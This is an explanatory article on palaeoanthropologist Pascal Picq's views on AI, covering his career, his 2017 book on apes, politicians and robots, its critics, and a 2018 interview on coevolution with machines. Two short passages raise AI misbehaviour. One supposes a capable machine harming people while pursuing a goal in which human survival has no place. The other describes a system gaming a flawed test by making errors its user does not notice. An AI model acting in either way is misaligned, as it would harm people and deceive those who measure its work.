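# Pascal Picq on artificial intelligence in French interviews and public talks

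## Who Pascal Picq is and where he speaks about AI

Pascal Picq (born 1954) is a French palaeoanthropologist, a scientist who uses fossils and comparisons with living apes to work out how humans evolved. French readers know him mainly through his popular books on human origins. Since at least 2017 he has also spoken about artificial intelligence (AI) to newspapers, broadcasters, companies and public audiences. AI is not his research field; he approaches it through evolution, asking what apes and early humans can teach people who now live alongside machines. The *Pascal Picq* entry in the catalogue of Odile Jacob, his main French publisher, includes two books on the subject, one from 2017 on whether apes, politicians or robots will take power and one from 2019 on AI and the "chimpanzees of the future".

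### Training and research

According to Hominides' *Pascal PICQ*, a profile on a French website about prehistory, Picq studied theoretical physics at Paris VI and prehistoric archaeology at Paris I at the same time. He then took a doctorate in vertebrate and human palaeontology. He went to Duke University Medical Center in the United States for postdoctoral study and stayed on as a research associate and anatomy instructor.

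He studied the skulls of hominids, a group in which he includes humans, their ancestors and the great apes. His questions were mainly mechanical, such as what a given piece of bone does when the animal chews, but he also asked whether natural selection, sexual selection or neither had favoured it. This was narrow, experimental anatomy that other anatomists can check. The laboratory's publication list for 1991–92, in the annual report by Coppens (1992) in *Paléoanthropologie et préhistoire*, includes two papers by Picq, W. L. Hylander and K. R. Johnson on mechanical stress and bone strain around the brow of primates. In a third, Picq and Hylander discussed the function of the heavy brow ridge and its relation to the transition from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*.

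Picq also studies behaviour, and this work matters more for what came later. He uses ethology, the scientific study of animal behaviour, to think about extinct species. In January 1992 he gave a seminar on the social life of Lucy, a small pre-human whose fossil is about three million years old. According to Coppens's summary, Picq tried to infer how she lived from her body size and her surroundings (food, predators, competitors, water and places of refuge). She would have belonged to an extended family of about twenty, on a territory of 30 to 200 square kilometres. At 11 or 12 she would have left for a neighbouring community and attached herself to a particular male there, while getting on well with the other females.

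Bones and teeth can support the estimates of size and diet, but no fossil shows the age at which a female left home. Inferences about family life have to come largely from living apes, and Picq placed Lucy's species close to bonobos. The method is reasonable but speculative, and it becomes more speculative the further a claim goes beyond the skeleton.

Picq has long objected to the picture of evolution as a ladder. In a 2001 interview with the public broadcaster RFI, which Hominides reproduces in part, he said that apes evolved alongside humans and are neither more nor less evolved. He pointed out that chimpanzees also show supposedly human traits, including tools, hunting, food sharing, laughter and empathy. He found it more plausible that both lines inherited these traits from a common ancestor six or seven million years ago than that chimpanzees acquired them all independently.

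By the mid-2000s he was writing mostly for a wider public. Coppens's (2006) report for 2004–05, in *Paléoanthropologie et préhistoire*, lists his articles in popular science magazines, a book on tigers, a conference paper ranging from human ethology to forecasting, and a chapter on science and the future of the human species. So his interest in humanity's future is much older than his interest in AI.

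### The post at the Collège de France

Almost every page that introduces Picq mentions the Collège de France, and a fair number misstate his position there. The Collège is a research institution in Paris whose professors give lectures open to the public. Each professor holds a named chair, and the existing professors elect new ones. Yves Coppens, one of the discoverers of Lucy, held the chair of palaeoanthropology and prehistory from 1983 to 2005, according to the Collège's page *Yves Coppens*.

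Picq worked under that chair as *maître de conférences*, an established academic rank below professor. English has no exact equivalent, so translators use "lecturer", "senior lecturer" or "associate professor". Any of these is fair, but "professor" is inaccurate. Coppens's reports of January 1992 and May 2005 both list Picq as *maître de conférences*.

Picq's academic position is easy to misstate. Odile Jacob's *Once Upon A Time The Paleoanthropology* (2014), a page for one of his books, lists him as a senior lecturer "in the Chair" of palaeoanthropology and prehistory, which a careless summary could shorten to holding the chair. PCA-STREAM's *Pascal Picq*, a contributor's page from an architecture practice with an online magazine, calls him a professor. He never held Coppens's chair. Another palaeontologist, Michel Brunet, held a chair of human palaeontology, according to Collège de France's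 *Michel Brunet*. The present chair of palaeoanthropology dates from 2021 and is held by Jean-Jacques Hublin, according to Collège de France's *Jean-Jacques Hublin*.

The most careful of the short biographies is *Pascal Picq*, from the Mexican publisher Herder. *Pascal Picq* describes him as a lecturer at the Collège from 1991 who was never a professor elected by the assembly, and who therefore "did not provide any teaching there" but took part in research. The Collège's records agree with this account of his position. The claim about teaching is too strong if teaching includes seminars, since Picq gave one in 1992 and another in 2005. It may refer only to the formal lecture course, which was Coppens's responsibility.

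Picq remained connected with the Collège after Coppens retired. He gave a talk, *Man and his evolution* (Picq, 2008), at a Collège symposium on the teaching of evolution, held under another professor's chair. More recently, *Pascal Picq*, his author page on the French scholarly journal platform Cairn.info, has described him as a former researcher at Duke and the Collège. The latest article it lists is from 2014.

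Picq has been a lecturer, not a professor, at the Collège de France. A lectureship there is a serious scientific post, but a listener who hears "professor" will wrongly assume that some of the most eminent scholars in the country chose him as their equal. The difference matters less for AI than it seems to, because neither rank in palaeoanthropology would make him an expert on computers.

People who discuss AI often distinguish "weak" from "strong" AI. Weak AI means machines built for particular tasks, such as playing chess or recognising faces. Strong AI means a hypothetical machine with a mind of its own. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or code on request, which have been widely known to the public since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. These systems fit neither of the older categories well, because a single chatbot can handle many tasks, but that range doesn't establish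 that it has a mind.

Judging what AI systems can do now, or will do in five years, requires knowing how engineers build and test them. Picq's research on skulls and apes doesn't cover this, and his physics degree, from around the 1970s, helps only a little. He is much better qualified to say whether chimpanzees make tools or how a new diet changed the human body. Evolutionary thinkers' remarks about AI typically mix claims about evolution with claims about technology, and expertise in the first doesn't automatically make them credible on the second.

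Hostile readers have made this complaint less patiently. *M. Picq fait de la prospective*, an angry review of the 2017 book by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group critical of technology, places him among the "old males" of academia. The reviewer says such men treat their expertise in a narrow area of research, real or sham, as a licence to pronounce on world affairs with more assurance than ordinary thinkers and plumbers. The criticism has some force against Picq's forecasts but much less against his statements about apes, where his expertise is real. It can't settle whether any given argument of his is sound.

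### How he came to address business audiences

Picq was talking to managers well before he talked about AI. *Pascal PICQ*, a biography by the business network FCE France from about late 2013, describes some fifteen years of lectures and seminars for company heads, which puts the start in the late 1990s. His favourite themes were evolution and change, leadership, adaptation and innovation, and sustainable development. He seems to have advised companies mainly through these talks and seminars.

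In 2009 Picq won a prize from the Cercle des Entrepreneurs du Futur, a business group concerned with foresight, for an essay on the "impertinent" company, meaning one that can evolve. In 2011 he published *Un paléoanthropologue dans l'entreprise* ("A palaeoanthropologist in the company"), which, according to its subtitle, is about how firms can adapt and innovate to survive.

The economist Christian Le Bas examines that book closely in *Faut-il suivre Un paléoanthropologue dans l'entreprise ?* (2017). According to Le Bas, the argument starts from the conditions for selection, which are that individuals differ, their numbers vary, and resources are limited. Picq holds that this is true of firms as well as animals, so firms are "like species" and cannot escape the mechanisms of evolution.

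He then describes two ways to innovate, named after the naturalists Darwin and Lamarck. Darwinian innovation first produces variety without regard to its use, and the environment then sorts the results. Lamarckian innovation responds to a demand from the environment, as when engineers improve an established line of products. A firm needs both, but Picq thought French industry was strong in Lamarckian innovation and short of the entrepreneurial culture that supports the Darwinian kind.

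The book also borrows a distinction between species that have few young and invest heavily in each (the K strategy) and species that multiply fast and rely on numbers (the r strategy). In Picq's reading, German luxury car makers follow K, while Fiat follows r, as Renault once did, and a firm can't easily switch from one to the other. The comparison is vivid and would probably appeal to executives, but how animals reproduce is not evidence about Fiat. Whether a mass-market car maker can move upmarket depends on its factories, brands and customers.

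Le Bas admired the book but objected that firms don't reproduce, so biological categories cannot be applied to them mechanically. Picq concedes this and warns against loose analogies but, in Le Bas's judgement, then overuses them. The more serious objection is that variations arise at random in Darwin's scheme, whereas companies choose what to work on and learn from earlier successes. They also test options internally, so much of the selection happens before anything reaches the market. Le Bas concluded that the two processes share real features but that analogy alone is not enough to understand them.

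Le Bas suggests that managers listen to Picq because he talks about their usual subject, how an organisation grows and survives, in such a different way that it feeds the imagination. Picq's own claim for the method is fairly modest. In a line that Le Bas uses as an epigraph, he says he treats Lamarck and Darwin as a "very heuristic" system of thought about whether societies can change. A heuristic can help people find ideas without showing that those ideas are right, and the same caution applies when Picq moves on from firms to machines.

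Picq came to AI through coevolution, an idea he already used. Biologists speak of co-adaptation when two species that depend on each other change together, as an orchid and the butterfly that feeds on it do. Coevolution, as Picq uses the word, is a broader chain of interactions in which a change in one species, technique or culture alters the selection acting on others. *Homo, le grand singe migrateur*, a school document on human migrations from the Académie d'Orléans-Tours that opens with Picq's biography, gives the example of early humans, whose cultural choices about food, movement and ways of life influenced their genes. When people take up a new food, those whose bodies cope well with it leave more descendants, who can then live in places or ways their ancestors could not.

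The same reasoning, applied to techniques instead of food, leads easily to AI. Speakers Academy, an agency that hires out lecturers, says he currently studies how human societies, from prehistory to transhumanism (the movement to extend human abilities and lifespan through technology), invent techniques that then force them to adapt. This description comes from a biography meant to win bookings, not a research paper, but it does show how organisers could invite him to speak about either Neanderthals or digital technology.

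Many of his affiliations are also with business. He is an expert for the Association Progrès du Management, an association for company heads, and has ties to the Académie des Entrepreneurs and to an industry body, the Fabrique de l'industrie. Speakers Academy also lists an observatory of "uberisation" (the spread of platform businesses modelled on Uber) and an institute of digital sovereignty. He has been a columnist for *Les Échos*, a national business daily, and *Sud Ouest*, a regional newspaper, and Académie d'Orléans-Tours lists him as a board member of the national natural history museum. None of these roles required research on AI, but they kept him in front of people who wanted to know what new technology would do to their companies.

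### The outlets and what they ask

The national press usually covers Picq through his books, as *Le Monde* did with the one from 2017. In such articles, a journalist selects and condenses, so some sentences are Picq's and others summarize him. In a column, he chooses the subject himself, within the interests of the paper's readers. On public radio, listeners hear his own words. The 2001 RFI interview covers the kind of questions a general audience wants answered, such as whether humans descended from apes and what sets the two apart.

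When a company publishes an interview with Picq, as the industrial design software maker Dassault Systèmes did in 2018, it chooses the questions and decides what appears. It has much more reason to ask how people will adapt to new tools than whether they should refuse them. The lecture market creates similar pressure. On its booking page, *Pascal Picq*, Speakers Academy offers clients advice on how to "tailor the narrative" to their audience. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Vers une médecine évolutionniste* reports a talk to doctors on evolutionary medicine, which he gave at the invitation of Groupe Pasteur Mutualité, an insurer for health professionals.

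Picq tends to return to fossils with university and museum audiences. At the Collège symposium of 2008 he shared the programme with the biologists Pierre-Henri Gouyon, Armand de Ricqlès and Guillaume Lecointre, any of whom could have caught a mistake about evolution. An audience of managers couldn't, and biologists would be no better placed than managers to catch a mistake about AI. For many of these events, only the organiser's announcement survives. These were written before the talks, so they are poor evidence of what Picq said, though they are a good guide to what the hosts hoped to hear.

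## The 2017 book and its coverage in Le Monde

Picq's 2017 book is titled *Qui va prendre le pouvoir ? Les grands singes, les hommes politiques ou les robots* ("Who will take power? Great apes, politicians or robots"). Odile Jacob's English page for the book, *Who will take power?* (2017), gives its publication date as 10 May 2017, three days after the second round of the French presidential election. The first part presents a dozen kinds of primate, including the baboon, the orangutan and the macaque. The second looks for Machiavellian behaviour among chimpanzees, and only the third is about robots. The summary on the publisher's page, a history of progress in seven periods, doesn't match these contents and may belong to another of Picq's books.

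Readers can check much of the third part through Pièces et main d'œuvre, the group that reviewed the book angrily. It copied out long passages with page numbers and reprinted parts of *Le Monde*'s article with the cuts marked. The group chose these extracts to embarrass Picq, but several of them help his case.

### The argument from *Planet of the Apes*

*Le Monde* ran its article on 7 July 2017 in its management pages, under the headline "Jungle numérique : suivez le singe" ("Digital jungle: follow the ape"). The journalist Margherita Nasi began with Pierre Boulle's novel *Planet of the Apes* (1963). In Nasi's summary, machines produce everything people need and tame apes provide all services. People stop using their bodies and minds and end up enslaved.

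Picq calls this decline the Planet of the Apes syndrome, and in the book he warns of a modern version, the "planet of the robots" syndrome. In Boulle's story the apes want power and take it, but Picq, in remarks quoted by Revue Politique et Parlementaire, does not expect robots to seize power and dismisses the comparison with the film *Terminator*. He says that if AI makes life so easy that people stop being active, they will make themselves dependent: "It is we who will give it to them. Passively." He calls this voluntary servitude, a phrase from Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French writer who asked why whole peoples obey a tyrant they could bring down by ceasing to obey.

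Picq then uses apes a second time, to test whether people can deal with minds unlike their own. Nasi quotes him asking how people can imagine working with artificial intelligences if they go on despising the intelligences closest to them in nature. Unless they change, he says, "we will be the slaves of the robots". Near the end of the book, he calls this the anthropological basis of the whole essay. He writes that our cultures still refuse to admit that apes have social and political intelligence, and that "for the same imbecilic reasons" they are not preparing to live with intelligent machines. He concludes that people must learn to understand both.

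Picq's claim about laziness can be made without reference to apes. Muscles waste when people don't use them, and someone who has forgotten how to do a job depends on the people or machines that still can. Whether relying on AI weakens mental skills in the same way is an empirical question, and most of the research on it is more recent than the book. Even Pièces et main d'œuvre agree that the will to live atrophies in people who make no effort. They call the idea an ancient commonplace, found in Greek and Roman stories of peoples softened by luxury, and point out that Clifford Simak told a version in *City* (1952), where dogs gradually replace their listless masters. They object that Picq misuses this old warning.

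The step from dependence to servitude is harder to justify, because servitude requires a master. La Boétie's tyrant fits that role because he wants to be obeyed, and a navigation app has no such desire. When people leave their decisions to software, power passes first to the companies and governments that run it. "Slaves of the robots" is therefore a figure of speech unless machines come to have aims of their own. Picq seems to have expected something like this, since he wrote that "cognitive" machines, which he equated with strong AI, would arrive in the near future. He also listed collaborative robots, chatbots and social robots as machines already moving into daily life. He was right to take chatbots seriously in 2017, but he gave no support for his forecast of strong AI, and his argument depends on it more than he admits.

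The link between apes and AI rests almost entirely on analogy. Chimpanzees and humans inherited much of their social life from a common ancestor, so a person can learn something about one by watching the other. AI systems are built by engineers and have no such ancestry, so watching bonobos would not explain why a program makes the mistakes it does. Contempt for apes also does not seem to have stopped many engineers from working well with computers. Pièces et main d'œuvre are too harsh when they say that the part on robots shares nothing but a cover with the two parts before it, but they are right that the connection is weak.

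A more modest version of the claim still holds. People who take human intelligence as the only real kind are likely to misjudge a machine, either by dismissing it because it isn't human or by assuming it must be human inside because it talks. Studying apes is one way to lose that habit, but studying octopuses or the history of computing might work as well. In *Le complexe des trois singes*, the philosopher Étienne Bimbenet (2012) makes a useful distinction between the results of primate research and the "vision of the world" that journalists, philosophers and some speculative primatologists build on them, and he objects to the excesses of the second. Picq's lesson about robots belongs to that vision of the world, although his remarks on chimpanzee politics start from the research.

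### Politicians as apes

Picq had compared politicians with apes before, in *L'homme est-il un grand singe politique ?* (*Is Man a Political Ape?*, 2011), which its publisher, Odile Jacob, presents as a book about the natural origins of politics. According to a notice on Hominides, he picked out behaviour in it that people share with many other primates, including mutual help, alliances to win power, "war" and lying. In 2017 he added comparisons with four French presidents, from Giscard d'Estaing to Hollande. He also joked that ENA, the school that trained much of France's governing class, stood for a neotropical school of acrobatics.

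Pièces et main d'œuvre see little here beyond human traits projected onto animals. That criticism is fairer to the jokes than to the research behind them. Primatologists, including Frans de Waal, whom Picq cites, have watched male chimpanzees form coalitions and switch sides. When Picq calls one of those males "magnanimous" or a "tyrant", he adds a human judgement to the observations.

Picq's serious point, quoted in Revue Politique et Parlementaire, is that the level of political debate has fallen badly, and that once speeches no longer offer a programme or a hope, only behaviour is left. "If we do politics without language", he says, we are back with the chimpanzees, whom he calls "the other political animal in Aristotle's sense". Aristotle did count some other animals as political, including bees, but he thought humans were more political because speech lets them argue about what is just.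 That supports Picq's worry about empty debate better than it supports his description of the chimpanzee. The comparison is still exaggerated, because even a bad speech uses language, and voters can hold a politician to it later.

Picq thinks this matters to AI because somebody has to decide what the new machines are for. Everything is changing, he says, "but without a vision of progress". He complains in the book that neither the media nor the parties' programmes dealt with such questions, and gives an example from his own experience. He was due to open a conference of the observatory of "uberisation", to which he belongs, at the National Assembly on 25 January 2017, but it was cancelled because of security problems. Picq admits that some participants, himself included, should have checked that they were registered, but he still sees the episode as a sign of the gap between politicians and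 society. The episode is weak evidence, and his general complaint was too sweeping, since Benoît Hamon, the Socialist candidate for president, was campaigning that same winter for a universal income, and automation was one of the standard arguments for it.

### Robots, jobs and an income for all

Nasi ended the article by writing that life on a planet of robots and AI is no catastrophe in itself and "can even be good news" if the wealth they produce is redistributed to fund an income for everyone. In the extract, this sentence is outside the quotation marks around Picq's words, so the wording is the journalist's.

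Picq's own text is more guarded. He describes a future imagined by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee in *The Second Machine Age*, without drudgery and with a comfortable minimum income for everyone, and asks whether such a society could avoid an ever wider split between elites and everyone else. He cites two films, *Elysium* and *In Time*, in which an elite enjoys eternal life above the rest of humanity, and says that transhumanist projects in California make the question serious. He raises these concerns before asking whether robots should have the work and humans the *otium* (Latin for leisure). He answers, "Yes, that would be a reasonable utopia".

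The idea was topical. In February, La Vie des idées (2017) explained that supporters of a universal income took seriously studies predicting job losses of about 10 per cent from automation in France in the short term. They also considered forecasts of up to four times as many losses within ten to 25 years. They expected digital technology to split work into very skilled jobs and insecure drudgery. The supporters included economic liberals, socialists and greens.

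Picq is closer to the liberals, though he would deny that this puts him on the right. He insists that liberalism began on the left, among the reformers and manufacturers of Birmingham's Lunar Society, some of whom fought slavery. He also praises *A Darwinian Left* by Peter Singer, who argues that the left should accept that people compete for status under any system and steer that competition towards cooperation. (Picq introduces Singer as an American biologist at Harvard, but he is an Australian philosopher who was then at Princeton.) An economy of entrepreneurs and robots in which everybody receives an income is broadly consistent with this outlook.

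The idea of an income for people without work fits less well with the rest of the book. Picq points out that Germany has more robots than France and also more industrial jobs, and he mocks people who still say that robots will destroy the last jobs. He would also rather install machines than move factories abroad. The German case shows that robots and employment can grow together, but not that the robots created the jobs. But if work is going to survive, an income for people without work is less urgent. The two positions are consistent only if the German example applies to the next few years and the utopia to a much later time.

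The reasonable utopia also bears an awkward resemblance to Boulle's novel, because in both, machines do the work and people have nothing they must do. Picq may avoid this problem with the word *otium*, which educated Romans used for time free for reading, writing and thought as well as for rest. On that reading, the income is safe as long as people spend their free time actively. Money alone won't bring that about. A society would also need schools, clubs, workshops and some reason to make an effort, and the passage on the utopia doesn't mention them.

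Pièces et main d'œuvre object to the income for a different reason. They expect the people who control the machines to pay everyone else a minimal allowance only while the others are numerous and energetic enough to cause trouble. They think common ownership would not help, because systems as complex as the railways or the internet need experts to run them, and the experts would rule. Much of this is grim prediction, ending in the disappearance of the powerless, but it makes a real argument that people can't strike if nobody needs their work. Pensioners can't strike either, but they have kept their pensions in many countries because they vote. So the safety of such an income would depend on how well democracy held up, and therefore on the politicians Picq was mocking.

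### The attack by Pièces et main d'œuvre

The group's review, dated 5 September 2017, contains insults, but it also makes four further objections that deserve an answer. The first is to the word "evolution", which Picq uses at the start of the book when he announces that a new phase of human evolution has just begun. The group replies that nothing about this change is natural. It argues that a particular class of people (scientists, engineers, managers, entrepreneurs) is making it happen, and that calling it evolution obscures their role by making the process seem impersonal. It adds that people who think they are struggling with machines are really struggling with the machines' owners.

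Picq has a partial reply. In a 2016 interview that he reprints in the book, he says that humans are "more than ever" the actors in these upheavals, often without realising it and with little sense of responsibility towards future generations. His fear of an immortal elite also shows that he knows the gains may go to a few. But the group objects to the very word "humans", because it spreads responsibility evenly over the engineer, the investor and the cashier whose job disappears. Elsewhere he writes of a connected society "that imposes itself on us". He also compares inventions to new biological traits, which he says follow no plan, whereas robots are planned and somebody pays for them. The group is largely right on this point, and calling the method a heuristic, as Picq did in his book on firms, doesn't remove the difficulty.

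It also argues that "adaptation" is a polite word for submission. Picq says people should be neither anxious nor glad about the changes under way, but must adapt. The group asks why people should submit to machines they never requested, or pay taxes for research that makes them redundant. It adds that the promised wealth consists largely of harmful goods and invented needs, and that producing it uses up the energy and raw materials of a finite planet.

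Picq uses "adaptation" in a more active sense than this suggests, to mean taking the variety that already exists and organising it differently. His whole warning about the syndrome is against passivity. He criticises machines too, complaining about GPS devices that send drivers anywhere and telephone menus that drive callers mad. The group also reads his hope for "augmented intelligence" as a command to merge with technology, and connects it with the cyberneticist Kevin Warwick's remark that people who refuse implants will become the "chimpanzees of the future". Pièces et main d'œuvre (2018) treat transhumanist plans for designing children as eugenics under a new name, which partly explains their alarm. But Picq's sentence about augmented intelligence does not call for implants, and it is easier to read as a hope that machines will help people think.

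His treatment of refusal is weaker. He writes that human societies hate change, which makes resistance sound like a habit when it may be a considered judgement. In his own terms, if a healthy society tries out many variations, then declining to build a certain machine, or banning it, is one of them. The group goes much further and wants to destroy the means of production before they destroy us. That would do enormous harm, which the review doesn't discuss.

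The machines themselves could also be a danger. If they became intelligent, autonomous and powerful enough to enslave people, the group says, it is hard to see why they would keep the human species alive, short of some extraordinary indifference or kindness. Picq would answer that robots are not going to take power. That answer works for machines with narrow tasks and no aims, but not for the strong AI that he himself expected soon, or for the digital world that he describes as slipping from human control. A machine could do great harm without hating anybody if it pursued a goal in which human survival had no place. Keeping fit and mentally active would not protect people from that. Picq has no good reply to this in his text, because he treats human laziness as the main danger and hardly considers what a capable machine might do to people who were not lazy.

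Lastly, the group finds apes a strange model. Nasi reports Picq's view that apes and monkeys have "invented" surprising adaptive responses to the great questions behind today's changes, and the notice in Revue Politique et Parlementaire uses nearly the same phrase. Yet the book opens with the statement that the great apes will have disappeared by 2050, which casts doubt on whether people should copy their responses. The group also accuses Picq of coldness towards the animals he studies.

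The accusation of coldness is wrong. According to Hominides, Picq campaigns to protect great apes and supports efforts to end medical experiments on primates. In the book he blames human destruction of the forests and says the loss matters much more than people think. His closing pages are less absolute than his first sentence, with a few survivors remaining in the last forests or, more probably, in zoos. Even so, "certainly" is too strong for this kind of forecast.

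A species can handle rivalry and sharing well and still die out when another species cuts down its forest, so the extinction of apes doesn't prove that their social life has nothing to teach. It suggests a different lesson from the one Nasi reports. Apes were well adapted until a more powerful newcomer took their habitat, and no adjustment on their part could have stopped it. Picq comes close to this lesson when he writes, following Darwin, that what made a species successful may not be enough once the world has changed. If machines ever stood to humans as humans stand to apes, telling humans to adapt would be poor advice.

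## The 2018 Dassault Systèmes interview and the idea of coevolution with machines

Picq gave a fuller account of how people and machines might change together in an interview with Dassault Systèmes, which sells software that engineers use to design aircraft, cars and factories. The interview, *Are machines, like animals, governed by the laws of evolution?*, appeared in the company's corporate report for 2018, and Dassault Systèmes (2019) posted the same text on its blog on 28 June.

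The interview's questions suit a corporate report, which is written for investors and customers. The interviewer first asks what determines whether people accept AI, but never asks Picq about jobs, who owns the machines, or whether a firm should ever decide not to build one.

Picq's answers aren't advertising, and he mentions none of the company's products, but one phrase appears in a different context from the year before. In a passage of the 2017 book reproduced by Pièces et main d'œuvre, he wrote that connected objects plunge people into a "Darwinian digital space" that increasingly escapes their control. In the corporate report, the same phrase follows a remark about platforms and blockchain driving businesses into "new entrepreneurial ecosystems", with no mention of losing control. Picq may have adapted his answer to suit the company, or the company may have cut the warning.

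### The black box and the study of animals

Picq starts from the report on AI that the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani led for the French government. One of its main recommendations was to open the "black box", a system known only by its inputs and outputs. The black box reminds Picq of behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied animals without asking what went on in their brains. A behaviourist would count how often a rat pressed a lever when food followed and ignore what the rat expected.

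The comparison is a good one, because an animal's behaviour may not show what it has learned. Rats that had wandered through a maze without a reward quickly found food there once an experimenter supplied it, so they had already learned the layout. An AI system may likewise have abilities that a particular test doesn't reveal. Picq is less precise about the history. He dates behaviourism to "some fifty years ago", when it was already in decline, and traces the black box to it, although the term comes from electrical engineering.

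Picq doesn't mention that behaviourists could not see inside a living brain in any detail, whereas engineers with access to an artificial neural network can read every number in it. The hard part for them is working out what the numbers do.

Picq then asks whether AI is moving from task-oriented "behaviorist" machines, which he equates with weak AI, to "cognitive" machines, the strong AI of the future. The question is more cautious than his 2017 claim, in writing, that cognitive machines would arrive soon. He asks it because machines now produce diagrams, hypotheses and analyses, which leads people to call them creative. Calling them creative for this reason is itself a behaviorist argument, since it relies only on their output.

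The question also confuses a method with the thing it studies. When cognitive science arrived, psychologists changed their minds about whether rats think, but the rats themselves stayed the same. AI systems do change from one year to the next, so Picq would need to say whether he expects the machines to improve or observers to get better at studying them. The English text also describes the cognitive machines as "sentient", which means able to feel, but a machine might reason well without feeling anything.

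Finally, Picq thinks the same deep cultural beliefs govern how people regard both animals and machines. He says this is why the Japanese are more advanced than the French in ethology and accept humanoid robots more readily. His claim about ethology has some support. In the 1950s, Japanese primatologists named individual macaques and followed them for years, which many Western scientists then thought improper. On the island of Koshima, they watched the habit of washing sweet potatoes spread from one young female to much of her troop.

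The link with robots is weaker. Japan also has big robot manufacturers, an ageing population and decades of comics about friendly robots, and Picq doesn't separate their influence from that of old beliefs about nature. If he is right, he also undermines his opening answer, that acceptance "boils down to what's actually going on in the machine", because the same robot would work the same way in Lyon and in Osaka.

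### Three coevolutions

In the interview, Picq distinguishes coevolution from co-adaptation, which he illustrates with the orchid and the butterfly. Most biologists would call that pair a textbook case of coevolution, so readers who know the word from elsewhere can easily misunderstand him.

Picq describes three coevolutions. The oldest links all living things and continues today. His example is the microbiota, the microorganisms that live in and on the human body, which medicine now understands better partly thanks to AI tools.

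A second coevolution, unique to humans, links people with their own techniques and customs. Inventions alter food, production, trade and social life, and these alter people in turn. Picq adds that humans can change "very rapidly" in body and mind. Children who eat better than their parents did may grow several centimetres taller, but genetic change is much slower. The ability to digest milk in adulthood took thousands of years to spread among herding peoples. Software that changes every few months leaves no time for genetic adaptation, so if people are coevolving with today's AI, it must be through habits, schooling and institutions.

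Picq says the third coevolution is "on the verge of occurring" and contrasts it with transhumanism. According to him, transhumanists believe that human life expectancy, health and cognitive ability peaked in the late twentieth century, and that only technological additions can improve them further. "I don't believe that is what will happen," he says.

Picq is making a forecast here, and he doesn't say that implants or longer lives would be wrong. He could have disputed the supposed peak, since life expectancy in France kept rising after 2000. But many transhumanists think longer life and sharper minds are worth having whether or not natural gains have stopped, and Picq doesn't answer that argument in the interview.

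Picq had written about transhumanism that year in *Le Nouvel âge de l'humanité* (Picq, 2018), a 331-page book published in May that explains the movement to a lycée pupil. Its summary places the digital revolution in a series of ages from the Palaeolithic through the Neolithic and the age of metals to industry. The foreign rights catalogue, which lists the book as *The New Age For Humanity*, goes further and calls transhumanism itself a new era. This wording is sales copy, and it fits the interview only if Picq takes transhumanism seriously as a sign of upheaval while doubting its predictions.

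His alternative is harder to picture. He says that technologies will completely transform people's relations with ecosystems and their knowledge of other species. His example is One Health, an initiative that brings human and veterinary medicine together against diseases that could cause pandemics. But vets and doctors who share data aren't coevolving with their computers, and the example would fit the coevolution of humans and their techniques just as well. Picq mentions coevolution with machines only briefly, in his first and last answers.

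### A person, a program and natural selection

Picq also makes the stronger claim that part of AI, "with its connected objects and learning algorithms", is already evolving towards what he calls artificial Darwinism. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) offers a way to test this by reducing Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. The third condition, inheritance, is missing from those Le Bas found in Picq's book on firms, and it is the hardest of the three to apply to machines.

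Suppose that Anna, a translator, uses a program that proposes a French version of each English sentence and learns from her corrections. In January she corrects thirty sentences in a hundred, and by June only ten. The proposals vary and Anna selects among them, but the program has changed only during its own working life and has no offspring, so the condition of inheritance isn't met. Anna has changed too, perhaps by no longer looking up idioms, but any children she has won't be born with that habit. She and the program have adapted to each other, but neither has evolved in Darwin's sense.

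Suppose the manufacturer runs a hundred versions of the program. Each month it withdraws the ninety that translators correct most often and makes nine slightly altered copies of each of the other ten. All three conditions hold, because the versions differ, their differences determine which ones are copied, and the copies resemble the originals. Engineers have used this procedure, known as an evolutionary algorithm, for decades, so artificial Darwinism exists. But it resembles pigeon breeding more than evolution in the wild, because the manufacturer decides what counts as success.

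Anna's working methods can also evolve if inheritance includes teaching, because apprentices copy them. Methods that suit the program bring in more work and attract more apprentices, and the manufacturer then keeps the versions of the program that suit those methods. The programs and methods now alter the selection acting on each other, which is coevolution in Picq's sense even though no gene has changed. His idea holds in this cultural form, but his examples fit it less well. Connecting a thermostat to the internet doesn't give it descendants, and a platform business can grow for years without reproducing.

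In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) similarly classes large language models, the programs behind chatbots, as systems that persist and change without reproducing. Engineers retrain them and carry the improvements into the next version, a process that resembles Lamarckian inheritance of acquired traits.

Rainey also describes how selection could come to act on a person and an AI system as a pair. Institutions would have to ensure that each child received a system derived from the parents' own, including what it had learned from them. The person and the system would then form a unit with offspring. Something similar might happen to businesses. They vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce, which was Le Bas's objection to Picq's comparison of firms with species. If a portable AI system held a company's routines and knowledge, someone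 could copy it into a new setting, where it would recruit new people and produce a firm much like its parent. Picq's analogy would then be much more accurate than it was in 2011.

The kind of evolution also affects its speed. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, mathematically modelled a population whose environment has changed. They measured how much growth the population loses by behaving in a way that no longer fits, and how many generations it takes to bring that loss below a set level. Darwinian selection can take arbitrarily long if the right behaviour is rare at the start, because it can only spread what already exists. Lamarckian inheritance removes that limit by letting individuals learn and pass on the result. If learning works well enough, adaptation is faster still when an AI agent generates several variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best.

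Lo and Zhao warn that the test may be wrong. If it rewards something other than the intended goal, more search leads the system to the wrong behaviour sooner, while the measured results keep improving. Anna's manufacturer makes this mistake if it counts the sentences she leaves uncorrected, because a version can score well either by translating accurately or by making errors she doesn't notice.

### From Warwick's implants to Picq's AI

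The interviewer asks Picq where the phrase "chimpanzees of the future", which appears in the interview's headline material, comes from. Picq replies that "one of the pioneers of robotics", whom he doesn't name, said that people who refuse to accept AI will be the chimpanzees of the future.

The remark comes from Kevin Warwick, then professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England. Pièces et main d'œuvre quote him, from *Libération* of 12 May 2002, as saying that people who decide to stay human and refuse implants will have a serious handicap and will form a subspecies, the chimpanzees of the future. In a 2018 interview, they gave the same reference but had him speak of people who refuse to "augment" themselves. Neither version mentions AI.

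Warwick meant this literally. He had a chip in his arm in 1998, and in March 2002 surgeons connected electrodes to a nerve there. That month, DW's *The Weird Metamorphosis of Kevin Warwick, World's First Cyborg* quoted an essay in which he called being born human "an accident of fate". In *La fusion de la chair et du métal*, Cerqui, an anthropologist who began following Warwick's experiments in 2004, points out that the main purpose of such implants is not medical.

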